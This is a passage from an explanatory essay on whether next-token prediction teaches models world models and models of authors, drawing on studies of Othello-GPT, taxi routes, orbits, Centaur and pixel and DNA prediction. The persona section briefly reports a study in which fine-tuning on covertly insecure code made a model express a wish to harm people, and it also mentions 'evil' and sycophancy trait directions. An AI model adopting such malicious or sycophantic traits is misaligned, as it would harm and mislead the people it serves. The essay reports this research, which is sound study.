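The claim that lower loss pushes models towards representing what produced their data has better support. Consider a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who knows the cycle but starts reading in the middle has to work out which position comes next:

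| Read so far | Chance that the next position is 0, 1 or random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

The next token is a coin flip in every row, but the reader's beliefs differ, and the difference matters one token later. If $b$ is the list of beliefs and $T^{(x)}$ gives the probabilities of producing token $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one, the ideal update after reading $x$ is

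$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, so that the new beliefs sum to 1. A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must carry these beliefs forward in its memory. It was less clear that a transformer would represent them, because it can look back at the earlier tokens.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a source with three hidden states. A belief about which state the source is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal. The researchers calculated the fractal from the theory, trained a small transformer on the source's output, and fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the triangle. The mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal, and the match improved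 as the loss fell. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the linear map alone did not produce the fractal.

In a second source, many different beliefs gave the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's activations followed distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they followed differences in next-token probabilities (R² of 0.31). The researchers found this pattern only when they combined all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that activations partway through the network form a different fractal, and that only the final activations match the theory.

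These sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The possible situations behind ordinary text far outnumber the dimensions of any network's activations, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. The theory doesn't yet predict what the model would leave out. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformer uses the beliefs they found.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

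An earlier experiment, based on the board game Othello, did test whether a network uses its internal picture of the world. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves doesn't show the current colours of the discs, so a person would have to replay the game to find out which moves are legal.

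*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

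A small neural probe could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit, so the network uses its internal board to choose moves. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a legal game.

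Linear probes trained to detect whether each disc was black or white had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

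Late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board appeared, so its representation of the board doesn't fully explain how it finds them. Editing that representation still changed the network's moves, so it may have more than one way of finding legal ones.

Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model that the network uses to predict moves. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the network was trained on millions of games containing only legal moves.

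### Places and dates

Language models also learn a good deal of geography and history. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through Meta's Llama 2 models, and trained linear probes to recover locations and dates. The table gives the R² on examples held out from the probes' training.

| What the probe recovered | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
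|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Larger models did better, which fits the claim that models with lower loss represent the world better. But a model might record only which country a place is in, while the probe learns where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location than the place itself. Leaving out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%. Random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates.

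Some individual units in the network also tracked time. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one of them at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out changed. They describe these representations as ingredients of a world model, not a "dynamic causal world model"; representing Lisbon's location doesn't enable a model to predict what will happen there.

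### An impossible map of Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether good predictions come from a coherent map. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of a start, a destination and the turns between them, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random drives.

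The results were excellent by ordinary standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Linear probes could usually identify the current intersection. Vafa and colleagues added two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should identify the continuations that are legal in one but not the other.

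| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Finds the differences between situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The test for the same situation is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model accepts even one continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. But the street plan that the researchers reconstructed from the third transformer's routes was also incoherent, with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to true routes at the transformer's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

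The flaws mattered when the transformers had to handle detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, the transformer trained on shortest routes completed only 69% of trips, down from 99%. The one trained on random drives still completed 99%, and it completed 74% when the chance was 75%. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random drives include many unusual situations.

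The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both strict tests and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed. So the best evidence for a learned world model survives these tests, but it depends on unusually varied data. Human text is varied too, though people choose what to write about and leave out much of what could happen.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, and the best model scored 0.53. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

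### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a trained network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. If it has learned Newton's laws, a new task based on those laws should be easy. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

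They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true values for our solar system. Its other predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, they used software to search for a formula that matched the forces it predicted. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, one of which was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

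The comparison is a little unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the transformer had little chance to learn the masses that the other model was given. This disadvantage doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. More fundamentally, predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces involved. Kepler used ellipses to predict orbits very accurately, decades before Newton explained why planets follow them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this history to distinguish a model that predicts what happens next from one that captures why it happens.

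The result is strong evidence that a network can predict very accurately without learning the simplest explanation, but weaker evidence that this network had no model of orbits, since a geometric model would have done just as well in training. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

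### A bag of heuristics

If the transformer learned neither Newton's law nor a correct street map, it may have learned a large collection of narrow rules. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one on Othello and one on mathematics, that describe such collections as "bags of heuristics". An Othello rule might be that if a player has just played C4 and the opponent held D4, D4 has probably changed colour. Enough rules like this can give the right board in nearly every ordinary game, though no single procedure covers all cases.

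The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues found signs that a network trained on Othello moves keeps only "enough of" the board to predict the next move. The researchers randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board position, fine-tuned networks on a few examples and checked whether different sequences of moves that led to the same position got the same answer. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one (0.71). Pretraining raised the score for four other network designs, but it made all five worse at telling different positions apart. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

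This seems to conflict with Shai and colleagues' finding that transformers keep distinctions that don't affect the next token. One possible explanation is that, in their second source, those distinctions were spread across layers and had largely disappeared by the last one. A network could therefore hold information about the whole board without relying on it when learning a new task.

The editing experiments are also compatible with a bag of heuristics, since a network can build a usable representation of the board from many narrow rules. Such rules are less reliable than a coherent world model because they work in situations like those in training but can fail elsewhere, as they did when the taxis had to take detours.

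### The octopus

A more philosophical objection is that even a flawless predictor of text would not know what the text means. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their messages, but has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

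Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, so by their definition a system that learns only from words cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts. They also make a claim about ability, using the example of an octopus that learns from two islanders' messages but can't help one of them fight off a bear. That claim depends on how much information about the world the text contains. The islanders' messages contain little, but the web contains a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons.

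Sutskever replies that even visual facts slowly make their way into text. He says that networks trained only on text know that red is more like orange than like blue. A 2021 study cited by Li and colleagues found a similar structure in BERT, whose activations for colour words partly matched a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Sutskever thinks that something easy to learn from pictures may take a great many words to learn from text.

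Text best preserves how things relate to each other. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe could place a country left out of its training examples roughly in relation to others, but needed examples from that country to find its coordinates, as we would expect if the model had learned the relative positions of places but not how they correspond to actual coordinates. A little extra information may supply that correspondence. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported in 2022 that language models could learn from a prompt how words for colours and directions correspond to a simple represented world. The octopus thought experiment therefore remains a reasonable argument about how to define "meaning", but a weak argument against learning the structure of the world from text.

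### Predicting what an action will do

A useful test for large models is whether they can predict the results of actions. Sutton says they can't, and that they predict what a person would say instead of what will happen. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes some evidence against this. In a system called WebDreamer, a language model describes the likely result of each possible action on a web page before choosing one. WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only react to the page. But errors build up over longer simulations, so the model's predictions are useful for a few steps but unreliable over many.

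*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that language models are a special case of world models, and that the world model is in their activations, not in the tokens. This classification is reasonable, but it leaves open how accurate those world models are. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) claims more cautiously that next-token prediction on diverse data "may implicitly learn" how actions change things. Further training on records of actions and their results can improve these predictions, and it can use the same next-token objective. As with the taxi routes, part of the remedy is data that shows the results of different actions.

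## Whether predicting text requires a model of its authors

The next word of a text depends on who is writing as well as on what the world is like. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The writer of that sentence probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a model that infers some of them will predict the rest of the page better. A writer's aims and skill also affect the text. A salesman and an angry customer describe the same kettle differently, and a beginner's chess games contain moves that a grandmaster would not play. The text rarely states the writer's beliefs, aims or skill, so the model has to infer them.

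Andreas claims that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested both claims on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and contains ten statements. An article by an A author is consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not.

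Suppose that the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and that authors who believe both draw on them equally. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Statements so far, all from list A | Author believes only list A | Next statement is from list A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

A model that ignored the author would stay at 50% in every row, so training rewards working out who is writing.

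Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both lists. A linear probe on the LSTM's activations at the fifth token identified the author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A articles, 89% of its output fitted an A author.

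The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, but it can continue an article as any of the three kinds of author would. Real authors are much harder to infer because they don't fall into three types or write lists of facts.

### The predictor and its characters

If a model can imitate many different people, it's misleading to identify it with any one of them, as the pseudonymous writer janus argued in a 2022 essay. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves but don't share the person's goals. A good predictor can produce either a fool or an expert, but no character can be more capable than the model that produces it.

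This makes it hard to measure what a model knows. Andreas discusses a test made up of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%. When it contained conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. Neither change to the prompt gave the model any information about the test questions, so the model knew more than its answers to the ordinary prompt showed.

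Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to.

Their account explains why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could lead it to express a wish to harm people, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is a malicious character. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly malicious.

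Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip decided whether the user would pose a harmless probability problem or ask for help poisoning a city's water. It assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually assigned about 50% to each. A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, so post-training had changed how the model predicted the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

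### Beliefs and traits inside the network

The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 was an early example of a network representing something about an author, and it affected the text the network generated. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues looked for representations of what a narrator believes, using stories from text adventure games and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. Their probes recovered the state of objects with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

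In such texts the narrator is usually right, so the probe may have found the state of the world instead of anyone's belief about it. Stories with a mistaken character can separate the two. Wentao Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could distinguish what a character believed from what was true, and that changing the probed activations greatly changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs. That year, Yida Chen and colleagues could also read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations, and changing these representations changed its answers.

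Models also represent character traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in activation space for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations made the model show that trait. Prompts and fine-tuning also shifted the model along these directions, as we would expect if training selects among characters the model already has. Christina Lu and colleagues found another direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

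These studies are good evidence that models represent and use some facts about people. The studies cover a few traits and simple beliefs, far less than a full model of anyone's mind.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Psychology experiments offer a more precise test, because researchers know what each participant saw and chose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical task, a participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this text to make a model called Centaur. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, only 0.15% as many as the original. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses.

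The table gives the average loss on people's responses, so lower is better. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
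| Logical reasoning, absent from the fine-tuning data | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment. Without any fine-tuning, Llama predicted new participants' choices almost as well as the specialised models did, which suggests that pretraining on ordinary text had already taught it something about how people choose.

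Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete whole experiments with its own earlier choices as input. On one slot machine task it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. On another task it reproduced the range of strategies that different people use, not just the average one.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. The objection is serious because the prompt usually includes a participant's earlier choices, and a model could predict many later ones from them without understanding the task. The runs in which Centaur relied on its own choices partly answer this objection, but they covered only three tasks.

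The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers objects that Centaur is unlike people in other ways. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers adds that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the same complaint in its title, though it praises the collection of experiments as a valuable resource.

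Centaur recalled the 256 digits, but people would forget most of them, so it does not reliably model people outside the kinds of experiment it trained on. Its recall also shows that a model can learn to predict human choices without acquiring human limits.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the objective of predicting human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

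One of his examples uses a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. Computing a hash is quick, but with a good function the only practical way to recover the input is to guess. Suppose a web page prints a hash followed by its input, a random password of eight lowercase letters. The writer chose the password and computed the hash from it, but the model reads the hash first, so predicting the password means finding the right one among $26^8$, or about 209 billion. A model that can't do this gives each letter a probability of 1/26 and has a total loss of about 26 nats on the password. The objective would therefore reward a model for cracking the hash, which the writer never had to do.

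Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A sentence in a scientific paper may report the result of months of experiments, and a writer may have spent an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word. Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting it. A teacher who can predict exactly which mistakes a pupil will make in long division is better at division than the pupil.

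In the essay's comments on LessWrong, some readers objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion that the models' task is harder than "being an actual human". One pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that there is no limit to how well this can be done either. The comparison is therefore between perfect performance at one task and ordinary performance at another. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that learning to imitate people can't produce abilities people lack.

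That narrower argument is sound about what the objective rewards, but training may not teach a network everything the objective rewards. No realistic network will learn to reverse a good hash function, and GPT-4 failed even on rare letter-shift ciphers.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another, and 1500 for a third.

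The result depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the model's likeliest options. If the model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the program chooses it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and sampling near 0 almost always picks the most likely option. With a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

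Zhang and colleagues proved that, at a temperature of 1, even a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher if all the teachers contribute equally in every situation, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the imitator in effect plays the teachers' most common move.

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among six bad moves, each bad move gets 10% and the best move wins the vote. If instead 45% choose the same bad move, 40% find the best move, and the other 15% divide evenly among three other moves, the bad move wins. The table shows how often a perfect imitator would play the best move.

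| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but makes the model almost certain to repeat a common misconception. It also can't help the model find a move that hardly anyone plays.

In the real games, most of the benefit came from a few positions, as expected if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Moves in the 1500 dataset were also less varied. They say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

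### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way a model can exceed the individual writers it learns from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three ways in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented experts who write about fictional people and places.

In the first test, the experts made independent errors and each knew only 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. In the second, experts had specialities and wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. A model trained this way can answer correctly even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about the subject.

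The third test required combining facts known to different experts. One expert might know where a person was born and another which language people speak there, and the model had to name the language of the person's birthplace. A model with 1 billion parameters got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. So a model can produce correct answers that none of the experts knew, although this one was much less reliable at doing so than at recalling single facts.

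In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested a more ambitious way to go beyond the training data, which is to ask the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may never have existed, but a good enough model might extrapolate from real people. The Professor Smith prompt is modest evidence that describing a better author can improve the answers. Abreu and colleagues' third test suggests that the answers can go beyond what any one author knew.

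Describing a genius in the prompt gives the model no new information about how a genius would solve a problem. The description can draw out and combine abilities that pretraining has produced, and how far these exceed the abilities of the best human writers is an empirical question. The achievements of current frontier models can't settle it, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

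## The same recipe on images, genomes and other sequences

Developers can train a model to predict the next DNA letter or the next pixel exactly as they would train it to predict the next word, because the chain rule of probability applies to all three kinds of sequence. Although nobody wrote the human genome and the pixels of a photograph don't express anyone's beliefs, next-token prediction should work on such data too, and keep improving with compute, if it is a general method.

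### Turning other data into tokens

Developers first have to write the data as a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary.

| Data | One token | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|
| Image, as raw pixels | The amount of red, green or blue in one pixel | 256 |
| Image, as learned codes | A visual pattern from a codebook | 32,768 in one recent model |
| DNA | One nucleotide | 4 |
| Medical history | One diagnosis | About 1,250 |
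| Sales or temperatures | A narrow range of values | About 4,000 |
| Robot movements | A narrow range of positions | 1,024 |

For numbers, a program usually rescales the series and then rounds each value into one of the fixed ranges. Sales of 80, 100 and 120, for example, become 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 after division by their average. Learned codes for images use two networks. One turns an image into a grid of number lists and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, and the other learns to rebuild the image from those entries.

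An image also has no natural first pixel. The chain rule is exact in any order, but some orders are harder to learn, as Finzi and colleagues found when they put the final chess position before the moves. Developers usually order pixels row by row from the top, so a model has to predict a person's hair before it has any information about the face. In a colour image 32 pixels wide, with three tokens per pixel, the pixel directly above the current one is 96 tokens back.

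### Scaling laws for images, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained nearly identical transformers on images, video, images with captions, and mathematics problems. In every case, loss followed a power law in compute plus a constant:

$$L(C)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The irreducible loss $L_\infty$ is interpreted as the entropy of the data. The exponent $\alpha$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.19, so using ten times the compute removed between 21% and 35% of the loss above $L_\infty$.

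For images they could estimate how far a model was from perfect prediction. The last column converts their fits into the training compute needed to come within one nat (the unit of the natural-log loss) of the minimum for a whole image:

| Image size | Tokens per image | Exponent | Compute to come within one nat (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 0.19 | $1.6\times10^{23}$ |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 0.16 | $1.5\times10^{30}$ |
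| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.10 | $2.3\times10^{46}$ |

Models with about a billion parameters nearly reached this level on the smallest images. The other two figures are far out of reach, since even Llama 3.1 405B used less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs. Henighan and colleagues don't expect practical tasks to need such near-perfect prediction. But when they fine-tuned their image models to classify photographs, accuracy kept improving with model size even where the prediction loss had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss seem to matter a lot for recognising objects.

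The mathematics results were less encouraging. Larger models solved more problems, but a model's score on problems harder than any in training depended almost entirely on its score on ordinary ones, with no further benefit from size.

Henighan and colleagues also reported that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data. The power-law form has held up better than the exponents, which shared a flaw with the 2020 scaling laws for text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* that the study used losses from partway through long training runs to estimate what shorter runs would achieve, which overstates the value of larger models. With separate runs, they got an exponent of 0.55 for 32 × 32 images, compared with 0.65 in the earlier study.

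The same year, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, tested what a pixel predictor learns. They trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 on small images, with no labels and no information about which pixels were neighbours. A linear probe on its activations then sorted the CIFAR-10 test images into ten categories with 96.3% accuracy, better than a conventional network trained with labels. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Image GPT*, gives 95.3% for SimCLR, a leading method that learned from unlabelled images without predicting pixels. As with the sentiment unit from 2017, the network had learned about objects only because they help predict pixels.

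### What it costs to predict every pixel

Few researchers followed up on Image GPT, mainly because other methods needed much less compute. Yan and colleagues returned to the idea with 105 training runs and found that pixel prediction scaled predictably. From their smaller runs, they forecast that a model with five times as much compute would classify 46.39% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the model they trained scored 46.41%.

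Pixel prediction was also very inefficient. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was over 400, compared with about 20 for text. Yan and colleagues attribute this to how little meaning a single pixel carries. The word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing, while a grey pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. They project that a pixel predictor would need around $10^{24}$ FLOPs to exceed 80% on ImageNet. Two established methods, MAE and DINO, reach comparable accuracy with $4.6\times10^{20}$ and $2.1\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, thousands of times less.

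Yan and colleagues expect pixel prediction to become feasible within five years. The projection extends about four orders of magnitude beyond their smaller runs and covers images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. The largest text models already use more than $10^{24}$ FLOPs, so compute isn't an absolute barrier. But developers have little reason to spend that much on something they can get for much less in other ways.

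The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting every pixel is the wrong objective. Most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and unimportant, so a network that tries to predict it wastes capacity. A text model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but there are too many possible video frames to list them all. LeCun proposes training networks to predict an abstract representation of what comes next, which can omit the unpredictable detail.

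The point about listing frames is weaker than it sounds, because the chain rule breaks a frame into pixels or codes, each with a short list of options. The point about waste has better support. DINO, which uses the least compute of the three methods, predicts no pixels and learns by giving matching outputs for different views of the same image. MAE does predict pixels, but it hides most of an image and fills in the missing patches all at once, and its main network processes only the visible ones. Handling pixels one at a time therefore seems to account for much of the compute, and predicting them for only part of it.

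### Learned codes and diffusion

Most autoregressive image models predict learned codes instead of raw pixels. *Emu3* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter transformer that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trained to predict the next token in a mix of text, images and video. Its tokeniser turns a 512 × 512 image into 4,096 codes, 192 times fewer than the image's colour values. Most training examples put the caption before the image, which teaches the model to generate images from captions, but others put it afterwards so that the model also learns to describe images.

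At the time, diffusion models dominated image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans up the whole image a little at a time. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Autoregressive | 0.39 |
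| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.55 |
| Transfusion | Both | 0.63 |
| Emu3 | Autoregressive | 0.66 |
| DALL-E 3 | Diffusion | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion | 0.74 |

A program that expanded the short prompts helped Emu3 and DALL-E 3. Emu3 did worse than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs. Overall, it matched good diffusion models but did not surpass the best ones.

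The claim in the paper's subtitle that next-token prediction "is all you need" is true only of the transformer. The tokeniser learned from four other objectives. The first compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel, the second estimates how different the two would look to a person, the third trains a separate network to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and the fourth keeps the number lists close to entries in the codebook. Together these objectives determine which details the codes keep, so most of the choices about what matters are made before next-token prediction begins. The developers also halved the weight of visual tokens in the loss to keep them from dominating the text.

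The successor, *Emu3.5* (Cui and Wang, 2025), applied the same objective on a much larger scale, with pretraining on over 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. Generating one code after another can take several minutes per image, according to BAAI's *Emu3.5* page, so the developers adapted the trained model to predict many codes in parallel with a form of diffusion. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) instead changes the order of prediction. It starts with a coarse version of the whole picture and predicts finer and finer versions, which suits images better than predicting them row by row.

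By 2025 autoregressive and diffusion models shared the lead in image generation. OpenAI described ChatGPT's new image generator as autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL-E models. In video, leading systems such as Google's Veo 3 still used diffusion. Diffusion models also improve predictably with compute, so this advantage is not unique to next-token prediction. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) is one of several studies that fit formulas to this improvement.

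### Reading genomes

DNA comes closest to text because it is a sequence of letters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a model with 40 billion parameters to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9.3 trillion letters from organisms ranging from bacteria to plants and animals. The model, Evo 2, can take in a million letters at once.

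It can also judge mutations, though nobody trained it to. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so harmful versions of a sequence are rare in genomes and a good predictor gives them low probabilities. *Statistical survey of the adaptive landscapes of 10,000 antibodies* (2026) gives the standard score, where $x$ is the mutated sequence and $\tilde x$ the original:

$$s=\sum_j\left[\ln p(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\ln p(\tilde x_j\mid\tilde x_{<j})\right]$$

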